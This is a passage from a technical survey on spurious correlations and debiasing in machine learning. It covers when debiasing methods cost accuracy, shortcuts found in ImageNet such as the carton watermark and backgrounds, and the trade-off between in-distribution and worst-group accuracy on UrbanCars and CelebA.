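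With random labels, that half of the penalty was active again, and accuracy fell to 66.68%. Tuning did not fully protect accuracy here, since setting both α and β to zero would have restored the baseline. U-EnD itself also lost a little accuracy at ρ = 0.99, the weakest correlation in the main experiments, scoring 88.05% with clusters from a fully trained network, against 89.10% for ERM. Clusters from a network trained for ten epochs gave 93.48%, presumably because the early features reflected colour more than digits.

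The protection also depends on having unbiased validation data. Ordinary held-out data are enough if the dataset contains no shortcut, but if it contains one, tuning on them would tend to turn debiasing off when it is needed.

### Corrections that disappear when the bias is rare

A method can avoid this dependence on tuning if its correction shrinks automatically when the data contain little bias. In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) designed such a method for question answering, where a model marks the answer to a question in a passage. They then asked whether debiasing is always beneficial.

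Their method uses four deliberately limited "bias models". One sees only the question word, such as "when". Another trains only on the sentence of the passage that most resembles the question, a third sees the passage without the question, and the fourth is a very small network. Each training example gets a bias weight:

F = the minimum, over the four bias models, of (1 − E_bias / E_full) × b

E_bias is the share of the dataset's questions that the bias model answers exactly right, and E_full is the same share for a full model. The value b is the probability that the bias model assigns to the correct answer for this example, or zero if it answers wrongly. Because F is a minimum, it is zero unless all four bias models answer correctly. One version of the method multiplies the example's loss by 1 − F, and another makes the training target less confident as F rises.

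In NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, all four bias models succeed on only 1.0% of the examples, so the method leaves about 99% at full weight. On NewsQA's own test data, the share of exactly right answers fell by 0.26 points with the loss-weighting version and rose by 0.14 with the other. On Natural Questions, where all four bias models succeed on 23.2% of the examples, the two versions gained 1.24 and 1.29 points. These results fit Wu and colleagues' prediction that debiasing would bring no gain when most examples are unbiased.

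A method that intervenes more often can substantially reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues applied an earlier method to Natural Questions and corrected only for word overlap, accuracy on the dataset's own test data fell by 5.34 points. About half of the examples have this bias, so the method weakened the training signal from a large part of the data.

NewsQA contains some shortcuts, since at least one bias model succeeds on 31.8% of its examples. The result therefore shows that a method does little harm when it rarely intervenes, but not that intervening would be harmless. Wu and colleagues also used knowledge distillation, training their models on a full model's probabilities, but did not use it for their baseline. Removing distillation lowered the loss-weighting version's in-domain score on Natural Questions by 0.60 points, so distillation could have hidden a small drop in score from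 debiasing on NewsQA, just as mixing could have on CIFAR-10.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, derive their weights from an explicit requirement that all examples count equally when the data are unbiased. Their method removes neurons from a trained network to make it rely less on a known bias. With C classes and a share ρ of bias-aligned examples, the weights are:

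- 1 / (Cρ) for a bias-aligned example
- (C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ)) for a bias-conflicting example

With ten classes and no correlation, ρ is 0.1 and both weights equal 1. At ρ = 0.99 they are 0.10 and 90.

This guarantee depends on correct bias labels. When there are none, De Moura Matos and colleagues substitute the predictions of a briefly trained network, counting an example as bias-aligned if the network classified it correctly. Suppose the data are unbiased and this network is 90% accurate on ten classes. The formula then treats ρ as 0.9 and gives weights of 0.11 and 9, so a hard or mislabelled example counts 81 times as much as a typical one. LfF has the same problem. The main experiments all use biased training data, so they do not test this case.

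### Language tasks with planted cues

A debiasing method can reduce accuracy even when it has correct information about the cue. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) studied three debiasing methods on two-class language and number tasks in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*. Each method uses p, the probability that a model relying only on a known cue assigns to the correct label. If an example does not contain the cue, p is 0.5.

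- Reweighting gives each example a weight proportional to 1 − p.
- Product of experts combines the main model's prediction with that of the cue-based model during training, so the main model gains little by learning the cue.
- Confidence regularisation trains a model to imitate an ordinary model's predictions, after making them less confident where p is high.

If the cue appears nowhere in the data, p is 0.5 for every example. Reweighting then gives all examples equal weight, and product of experts multiplies both classes by the same number, so both methods become ordinary training. Confidence regularisation still differs from ordinary training because it raises the ordinary model's probabilities to the power 1 − p and rescales them, which turns a 90% prediction into a 75% target.

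All the training sets in Ravichander and colleagues' main experiments contain at least one planted cue, so they did not test this case. But they measured accuracy on test examples without cues, which indicates how well a model has learned the task itself. They built six tasks, three with pairs of number sequences and three with pairs of sentences, and trained the language model BERT on them. The next table covers the experiment in which a single word or number was the only planted cue. It omits two harder tasks, on which accuracy stayed near 50% with or without debiasing.

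| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Compare the sums of five numbers | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" statements | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |

Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though the methods were given the exact cue and largely removed the models' reliance on it. One likely reason is that an example with the cue also contains information about the task, so a method that discounts the example also discounts that information.

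In another experiment, the training data contained a second cue that the methods did not target, a match between the two inputs. Reweighting raised the share of predictions on the sums task that agreed with this cue from 60.6% to 90.4%, although accuracy on cue-free examples fell only from 83.0% to 80.1%. A model can therefore switch to a different shortcut with little change in accuracy. Confidence regularisation was less prone to this, and on three of the six tasks it slightly reduced reliance on the second cue.

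### Large learning rates instead of a debiasing step

If ordinary training made a network robust enough, there would be no need for a separate debiasing step that might lose accuracy. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that ordinary training can do this to some extent. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network's weights. On several image datasets with a planted shortcut, larger learning rates led to higher accuracy on test data without the shortcut.

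Their explanation starts with a network that has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, both when the shortcut is right and when it is wrong. In an invented two-class example with 975 bias-aligned and 25 bias-conflicting images, suppose the network gives 73% probability to the label the shortcut indicates. The loss is 0.31 on each bias-aligned image and 1.31 on each bias-conflicting one, so the bias-conflicting images account for about 10% of the total. If the probability rises to 99.3%, the losses become 0.007 and 5.01, and the same 25 images account for 95%. They then dominate the updates and push the network away from the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for two-class tasks. In their experiments, accuracy on unbiased test data was also higher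 when bias-conflicting images reached a larger peak share of the loss during training.

LfF's weights are meant to produce a similar emphasis. On shortcut-free data, confident mistakes on mislabelled images can dominate ordinary training for a while too, but typical images regain their influence if the network starts to fit them poorly. LfF's weights largely prevent typical images from regaining that influence.

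Barsbey and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10, on the similar CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet. Larger learning rates again tended to give higher test accuracy, although training fails if the rate is too large. The plotted accuracies range from roughly 60% to 75% on CIFAR-10, 30% to 45% on CIFAR-100, and 62.5% to 64% on ImageNet. These gains are relative to small learning rates in a plain training setup, and even the best CIFAR-10 result is far below the 92.94% that Morerio and colleagues' ERM network reached. A practitioner who has already tuned the learning rate for accuracy probably has most of the benefit.

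These results may not be a test on shortcut-free data either. Barsbey and colleagues believe that large learning rates help on ordinary datasets because these contain hidden or rare spurious correlations. They estimated how much each pixel influenced predictions on the two CIFAR datasets and found that networks trained with larger rates relied less on the background. This supports their explanation but does not rule out others, since the learning rate affects training in many ways. If they are right, the CIFAR-10 images that Morerio and colleagues treated as apparently unbiased also contain shortcuts, and learnable mixing may have improved accuracy by weakening them.

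### What the harmless methods have in common

The methods that preserve accuracy let typical examples keep most of their influence on training. Wu and colleagues' method intervenes only when four bias models agree, and learnable mixing includes a typical image in every blend. Kuang and colleagues' patch-shuffling method has a similar effect on unbiased digits. EnD does not change the examples' weights. It is harmless if its labels describe an irrelevant feature or if tuning turns it off, whereas LfF has no safeguard comparable to those of the other methods.

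Only two of these tests used training data without a known shortcut. The Biased-MNIST test gave the method correct colour labels, and the CIFAR-10 test compared the method with a baseline that had no mixing. A stronger test would give ERM the same augmentation, distillation and tuning effort as the debiasing method, and choose the settings using only ordinary held-out data. It would also test the same settings separately on biased data, because tuning can switch a method off, and the method then matches ERM on shortcut-free data but offers no protection when there is a shortcut.

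## The view that ImageNet is not free of shortcuts

Barsbey and colleagues suspect that ordinary image datasets contain hidden spurious correlations. Other researchers have identified specific ones in ImageNet, including a watermark that affects one class, backgrounds that affect many, and several hundred other cues. If models depend on these cues, ImageNet is a poor example of shortcut-free data, and debiasing could lower accuracy there by removing useful cues. The evidence that models depend on them is strong for some cues and doubtful for others.

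### The carton watermark

Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. Li and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, and found that a ResNet-50 focused on the watermark when it predicted "carton".

To measure this reliance, they made a test set called ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark over the centre of every validation image. The watermark reads "shortcut" in Chinese. It didn't have to match the text in the training images, because they had found that models respond to such a watermark even when the text differs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. The table shows the changes in percentage points for some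 of these models. CLIP was trained on images paired with text from the web, and the other models in the table were trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons only | Rise in average probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix augmentation | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 | 1.9 |
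| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | 1.2 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | 0.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |

The results on cartons are the best evidence for the shortcut. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88% when a mark was added, even though covering part of a box should make it harder to recognise.

The drop in accuracy over all classes is harder to interpret. If it came entirely from mistaking other objects for cartons, the average probability of "carton" should have risen by a similar amount. For ResNet-50, that probability rose by only 7.6 points while accuracy fell by 26.7, so most of the new errors were probably predictions of other classes. The overlay hides part of the object and is unfamiliar in most classes, and either could cause errors without any shortcut. The 26.7-point drop therefore probably overstates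 how much ResNet-50 depends on the link between watermarks and cartons.

More training data does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection of up to two billion images used to train some versions of CLIP. Those versions also recognised cartons more often when the watermark was present.

None of the carton images in the standard validation set has a watermark. This probably explains why ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, far below its overall accuracy. The carton shortcut seems to lower accuracy even on ImageNet's own validation set, which is unusual among the cues in this section.

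### Backgrounds

Backgrounds could matter in far more classes. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a test of how much models depend on backgrounds. It sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. Xiao and colleagues cut the object out of each image and pasted it onto a background from another image. The new background comes from an image of the same class in a version called Mixed-Same, and from an image of a randomly chosen class in Mixed-Rand. For example, a beetle might sit on a leaf from another insect photograph in Mixed-Same and on a road in Mixed-Rand.

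The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Cutting and pasting leaves visible traces in both versions, so the subtraction should largely cancel their effect. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested. It was larger, from 13 to 22 points, for networks trained only to recognise the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues examined whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained the difference, but their preliminary tests supported neither explanation.

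Some of the paper's most striking numbers come from these nine-class networks and may not apply to an ordinary ImageNet model. Networks trained on images with the object removed reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain information about the class, but this doesn't show that a network relies on them when the object is present. ImageNet-trained networks scored between 12% and 21% when tested on backgrounds alone.

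Xiao and colleagues also report that nine-class networks need the background for about 35% of images. They counted images that a network classified correctly in the original but not when the object was on a random background. This count includes errors caused by the pasting itself. Pasting lowered the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by 14 points, from 96.2% on the original images to 82.3% on Mixed-Same, where the background still matches the class. That drop is more than twice the background gap.

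A deliberately misleading background does much more harm than a random one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. But few photographs have a background chosen to mislead, so the gap of 6 to 14 points better indicates how much classifiers typically depend on the background. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022), adding noise to the object lowered performance more on average than adding it to the background, which also suggests that the object usually matters more. The reverse happened for some images and highly accurate models.

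ImageNet-9 does not show how many of the 1,000 original classes depend on background, because it merges them into nine. Confusing two breeds of dog is not an error on ImageNet-9, so the test also misses cases where the background helps a model tell similar classes apart.

### Frequency patterns

Some possible shortcuts are not separate objects or regions. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns of different fineness and orientation, called frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for small sets of frequencies from which a model can recognise a class. Such a set usually corresponds to a texture but can also correspond to a simple shape or colour.

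There are far too many combinations of frequencies to test them all, so their method narrows the search in six stages:

1. It divides the frequencies into large blocks and draws hundreds of random combinations, each containing 60% of the blocks.
2. It filters training images so that only the chosen frequencies remain, and measures the model's loss on each class.
3. It keeps the combinations with the lowest loss for each class, divides them into smaller blocks and repeats the process.

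About 5% of the frequencies are left at the end, since 0.6 to the sixth power is 0.047. One search of ImageNet takes about nine days, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate that an earlier method would need 354 days.

They then filter a class's test images in the same way. If the model still recognises more than a chosen share of the filtered images, they count the class as subject to a shortcut. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes exceed each of three thresholds.

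| Model | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT, a compact transformer | 781 | 142 | 3 |

The number of affected classes therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A 10% threshold means recognising just over 5 of a class's 50 test images. This is well above chance, but it is weak evidence that the frequencies determine the model's usual answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the random search can also miss strong shortcuts.

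The only class above 90% for ResNet-18 was "window screen", where the network recognised 94% of the filtered images but only 66% of the originals. A fine grid is what makes something a window screen, so it is doubtful that this correlation is spurious. The measure also ignores false positives. If the filter made almost any picture look like a grid, the class would score high even if the network did not rely on those frequencies in normal images.

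Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on shortcut classes and other classes across several test sets. Models did better on the shortcut classes in ImageNet's own validation set, ImageNet-v2 (a newer test set collected in the same way) and ImageNet-C (which adds noise, blur and weather effects). They did worse on the shortcut classes in ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys. On black-and-white sketches, the two groups of classes scored about the same. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to texture, which remains in the first three test sets but is missing or different in the other two.

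A model could rely on these patterns and still be robust. CCT had far more shortcut classes than ResNet-50 and similar accuracy on ImageNet (80.6% against 80.1%), but it scored higher on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the frequencies, because the models differ in other ways and the shortcut classes may be easier than the rest. They do suggest that a texture can help under some conditions and hurt under others.

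### The dispute over texture

Wang and colleagues link their findings to the widely held belief that ImageNet-trained networks rely more on texture than on shape. That belief rests mainly on a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard ResNet-50 classifies 70–80% of such images by texture.

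*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes what this result means, pointing out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an unfair advantage. *Visual Anagrams* supports this objection, since removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training them on stylised images did.

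Burgert and colleagues removed one type of information at a time instead of making two types conflict. They smoothed the images to reduce texture, converted them to greyscale to remove colour, or shuffled square patches to disrupt shape. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They used 800 images in 16 broad categories. The table shows how much of the original accuracy two ResNet-50s and a group of people kept on the altered images.

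| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance. However, their interventions were not equally strong. By their measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in the images, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have lowered accuracy more, so the comparison does not establish how much more the network relies on shape than on texture. Still, an accuracy of 80% with about half the texture removed is evidence against extreme dependence on texture.

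Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, made 6,000 images that each show a recognisable shape or a recognisable texture, covering ten shape categories and ten texture categories. They recorded how high each model ranked the correct label among all its possible labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, those that made better use of both shape and texture tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy.

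Models' use of texture is thus weak evidence that ImageNet contains shortcuts. A standard ResNet-50 does not seem to rely mainly on texture, and an object's own texture, such as the surface of a strawberry, is part of the object. A texture is more clearly spurious if it belongs to something else in the picture, such as the water around an otter.

### Searches across all 1,000 classes

Finding cues of that kind requires looking at each class separately. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this with a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because such a network's features are easier for people to interpret. For each class, they selected the five neurons in the last hidden layer that contributed most to it. Human reviewers then looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and judged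 whether the neuron responded to the object or to something else. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes.

The neurons then provide a way to sort the images within a class:

Spuriosity = the average, over the class's spurious neurons, of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

One spurious neuron for the otter class responds to water. If its activation averages 2.0 across the class with a standard deviation of 0.5, an image of an otter in a river with an activation of 3.0 scores 2, and an image of an otter on a lawn with an activation of 1.5 scores −1.

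Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest score and the ten with the lowest in each of the 357 classes. All 89 models did worse on the low-scoring images, by roughly 10 to 30 points on average. Classes with a large gap in one model tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the architecture or training method.

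The gap may partly reflect other differences between the images. An otter away from water might also be partly hidden or in an unusual pose, which would lower accuracy even for a model that did not rely on water. Still, the test uses real ImageNet photographs, so it avoids the traces that pasting and overlays leave.

In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, meaning that models did better when the cue was absent. On images of car wheels, accuracy was 54.2 points lower when the rest of the car was prominent. When the whole car is visible, the type of car is often a reasonable answer, since it is also an ImageNet class. Some of these errors therefore occur because a photograph shows objects from several classes but has only one official label. Such conflicts could be common, since 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of another class.

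Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard. They looked for features that can trigger a class even when the object is absent, and called them harmful. Their method has four steps:

1. For each training image of a class, it multiplies the activations in the network's last hidden layer by the weights for that class.
2. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which these values vary. A direction often corresponds to a distinct group of images, such as hummingbirds at a feeder.
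3. For the strongest directions, it starts from a plain grey image and changes the pixels to increase that direction's contribution to the class score.
4. A person looks at ten of the resulting pictures per class, together with training images and heatmaps, and marks those that mainly show something other than the object.

The labelling took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained in 233 classes. For instance, a bird feeder triggers "hummingbird", graffiti triggers "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves trigger "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues report that the search which produced the 630 features had missed all three, so neither list is complete.

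They confirmed the effect with real photographs. For 100 of the features, they collected 75 images each that show the feature but not the object, a collection they called Spurious ImageNet. They rated each model by the probability that it gives a higher class score to a test image of the class than to one of these images. A perfect model would score 1. The network used in the search scored 0.63, and ConvNeXt-L, a more modern network trained only on ImageNet, scored 0.80. Training ConvNeXt-L first on a larger version of ImageNet raised its score to 0.91, perhaps because that version has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders.

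These scores show that the errors occur in many models, but not how often they occur in practice. Neuhaus and colleagues included an image only if at least two of four test models gave it the wrong class, so the collection consists of images already known to cause errors.

Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024), in *WASP*, search for spurious concepts in a model's weights instead of its activations. They use CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. Each class in the final layer starts with the vector for its name, such as "fire truck". As the layer trains on ImageNet, the vector moves towards whatever helps to identify the class in the training images. Păduraru and colleagues then extract phrases from automatically written image captions, remove those related to any class, and score the rest:

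Score = similarity of the phrase to this class's vector − its lowest similarity to any class's vector

A high score means the phrase is much closer to this class than to at least one other. WASP keeps the highest-scoring phrases for each class, up to the point where the scores level out. Unlike methods that study a model's mistakes, it can find a concept even if no validation image exposes the problem.

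Păduraru and colleagues tested three of WASP's concepts on generated images, making 1,000 for each prompt and checking them by hand. CLIP recognised a peafowl in every image when it appeared alone, but in only 5.3% when firemen stood beside it. In 93.4% of the images with firemen, CLIP predicted "fire truck", although there was no truck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of the same images. When shrimp and pasta appeared near a Bernese mountain dog, CLIP's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of its predictions were "American lobster", the class that WASP had linked to shrimp. Other things in the scene probably caused many of the remaining errors. These three chosen examples show that such failures exist, but not how many of WASP's concepts have a similar effect.

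### How much the shortcuts affect ordinary accuracy

A defender of ImageNet as a test case could accept these findings and still argue that its shortcuts hardly affect ordinary accuracy. Most of the cues also appear in the validation set, where they usually match the correct label. A model that associates feeders with hummingbirds will do well on images of hummingbirds at feeders, and a test made up of ImageNet classes will rarely include an empty feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues note that this kind of error need not lower test accuracy.

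Many of the cues also affect few images. If ResNet-50 recognised cartons as often as it recognises other classes, it would classify 14 more of the 50,000 validation images correctly, a gain of 0.03 percentage points. Feeders are clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, whereas 95% of the Waterbirds training images have a matching background. Neuhaus and colleagues found no harmful feature in 767 of the 1,000 classes, though some of these classes could contain cues they missed.

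The argument has exceptions besides cartons. Fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, but the jets are more common in the fireboat training images, so models mislabel many fountains as fireboats. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the water jet as a known shortcut for telling fireboats from lifeboats. The low-scoring images in the spuriosity rankings are also in the validation set. With a gap of 20 points, raising accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring images in each of the 357 classes to the level of the ten highest would add about 1.4 points to overall accuracy (20 × 0.2 × 0.357). This estimate is generous because it assumes that the cues cause the whole gap and that a model could stop relying on them without losing accuracy elsewhere.

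Whether ImageNet is free of spurious correlations therefore depends on which of Bell and Wang's tests one applies. It clearly fails the relevance test, since a feeder is not part of a hummingbird. It nearly passes the generalisation test if the model only has to work on the standard validation set, because most of the correlations hold there too. It no longer does once the model has to handle drawings, unusual backgrounds or pictures that show the cue without the object.

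The damage that Kuang and colleagues describe could still occur on ImageNet, despite its shortcuts. It occurred in their experiments even when one colour was strongly correlated with a digit. Most of their images lacked that colour, and most ImageNet photographs may similarly lack a strong spurious cue.

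## Whether lost accuracy is damage or the loss of a shortcut

When accuracy falls after debiasing, the method may have damaged the classifier, or it may have removed a shortcut that still worked on the test set. People who disagree about how common shortcuts are in ImageNet can therefore disagree about whether the same drop proves harm. Simple arithmetic shows when a lost shortcut can explain the drop.

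### When giving up a shortcut must lower accuracy

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and a shortcut such as the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the images. A rule that uses only the shortcut has an in-distribution accuracy of p. Let a be the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the core feature. A classifier that can use both features can do at least as well as the better of these rules. If p is greater than a, restricting the classifier to the core feature therefore lowers the best achievable in-distribution accuracy by at least p − a, however good the debiasing method is. With p = 95% and a = 91%, the drop is at least four percentage points.

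A shortcut can also help when p is below a, because a classifier can reserve it for images where the core feature is unclear. In an invented example, 80% of bird photographs are clear, and the core rule gets 99% of them right. The other 20% are blurred, and the core rule gets 60% of those right, so a is 91.2%. The best classifier uses the bird in the clear photographs. In the blurred ones, it uses the background if the background is right more than 60% of the time. The table shows the result for three values of p, assuming the background is equally reliable in clear and blurred photographs.

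| p | Best classifier, in-distribution | Cost of giving up the background | Same classifier when background and label are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.2% | 7.0 points | 89.2% |
| 80% | 95.2% | 4.0 points | 89.2% |
| 50% | 91.2% | none | 91.2% |

At p = 50%, the background predicts the label no better than chance. A model loses no accuracy by ignoring it, so any drop in accuracy must have another cause. Colour was also at chance level in Kuang and colleagues' unbiased digits, where LfF lost 24 points.

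A drop can also have both causes. If e is ERM's accuracy and d is the debiased model's, then:

e − d = (e − a) + (a − d)

The difference *e* − *a* is the accuracy lost by giving up the shortcut, and *a* − *d* is the damage. Nobody can observe *a* directly, but a balanced test set gives a lower bound. If the shortcut is unrelated to the label in that set, and the core feature is equally clear in every group, no classifier can beat the best core rule there, so *a* is at least as high as any classifier's score.

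### UrbanCars

UrbanCars makes this calculation possible. Li and colleagues built it by pasting a car and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, onto an urban or country background, such as an alley or a forest road. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set contains every combination equally often, and Li and colleagues calculate in-distribution accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each combination by its frequency in the training data.

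*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) compared ERM with Group DRO, which had labels for both shortcuts, and with its own method, also called Sebra, which trained without these labels. The table also includes Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), which trains on images with swapped backgrounds and objects. The last column is calculated from the published shortcut gaps.

| Method | In-distribution | Worst group | Balanced test, calculated |
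|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 33.2% | about 74% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.7% | about 84% |
| Sebra | 92.5% | 73.8% | about 85% |
| LLE | 96.7% | not reported | about 94% |

Group DRO and Sebra more than double ERM's worst-group accuracy, but their in-distribution accuracy is 6.0 and 5.1 points lower than ERM's. Both score below the 95% in-distribution accuracy that a rule based only on the background, not the car, would get. That useless rule would therefore seem the better classifier if in-distribution accuracy were the only measure.

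However, the lost shortcuts do not seem to explain the whole drop in accuracy. LLE's balanced score suggests that the car alone is enough for about 94% accuracy. Giving up both shortcuts should then lower accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, which leaves roughly 2.5 points of Group DRO's loss and 1.6 of Sebra's unexplained. These remainders are uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 1.2 points for Group DRO and 2.1 for Sebra. The published figures also probably come from different runs, since ERM's gaps imply 28.4% accuracy when both cues are unusual, which is below its reported worst-group accuracy. LLE also had an advantage because its swapped images directly indicate which cues to ignore. The remainder is therefore damage that a better-informed method can avoid, but Group DRO may have been unable to avoid it with the data it had.

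The method SUBG shows damage much more clearly. It discards training images until every group is as small as the smallest. The rarest group has 0.25% of the 4,000 images in each class, so only about 80 of the 8,000 images remain. SUBG largely stops using the shortcuts, with shortcut gaps of at most 6.3 points, but its in-distribution accuracy is only 71.1% because it has too few images left to learn about cars.

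A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a method is harmless either. When Li and colleagues gave Group DRO labels for the background only, in-distribution accuracy was 1.8 points lower than with ERM, but the gap for the second object grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. The classifier had switched shortcuts, as in Ravichander and colleagues' language tasks.

### Hair colour in CelebA

The same trade-off appears in photographs that are not composites. *Let Samples Speak* compares methods for recognising hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature. Its own method, NSF, moves the features of all images in a class towards an estimate of what their average would be without the bias.

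| Method | In-distribution | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| NSF | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| JTT | 88.0% | 81.1% |

Group DRO gains almost 42 points on the worst group and loses 2.7 points in-distribution, which seems a reasonable loss for giving up a shortcut. JTT loses 7.6 points, 4.9 more than Group DRO, and still does worse on the worst group. By this measure, at least those 4.9 points brought no extra robustness. Group DRO used group labels, so this comparison again shows what is possible with more information.

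*Let Samples Speak* also swaps the two features, so that the task is to recognise gender and hair colour is the spurious feature. ERM scores 98.6% in-distribution and 90.6% on the worst group. NSF raises worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points and lowers in-distribution accuracy by 2.8 points. Since ERM does well even on its worst group, it cannot depend very heavily on hair colour, so damage probably accounts for much of the drop.

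### Losing accuracy without losing information

The calculation so far assumes that a classifier restricted to the core feature learns the best core rule, but with limited data it may not. When it doesn't, removing a spurious feature can increase the error even if the feature adds no information, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

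Khani and Liang study linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The target and the spurious feature are each an exact weighted sum of the core features, with no noise. Because there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. They assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier work found that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to do so.

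In their simplest example there are two core features, z₁ and z₂:

- The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂.
- The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is some fixed number.
- The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

The core model uses only z₁ and z₂. To fit the example it needs a weight of 2 on z₁, and it gives z₂ a weight of 0 because any other value would increase the sum of squares. The full model can also use s. It splits the weight equally, with 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² = 2 is smaller than 2² = 4. Its prediction is therefore:

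z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The full model implicitly gives z₂ a weight of α through s, even though z₂ did not vary in the training data. The true weight is 2, so the core model's weight is off by 2 and the full model's is off by |α − 2|. The full model is therefore more accurate when α is between 0 and 4. For a test example with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the correct answer is 4 and the core model predicts 2. The full model predicts 3 if α is 1, 4 if α is 2, and 7 if α is 5.

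The core model has lost a guess about something the training data do not cover, and that guess can be good or bad. It has not lost information, because s depends entirely on z₁ and z₂. Its error also differs from the damage that LfF causes, since nothing has distorted its training.

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 states exactly when the guess helps. It separates the directions in which the training examples vary from those in which they do not. Removing the spurious feature increases the error if and only if two conditions hold:

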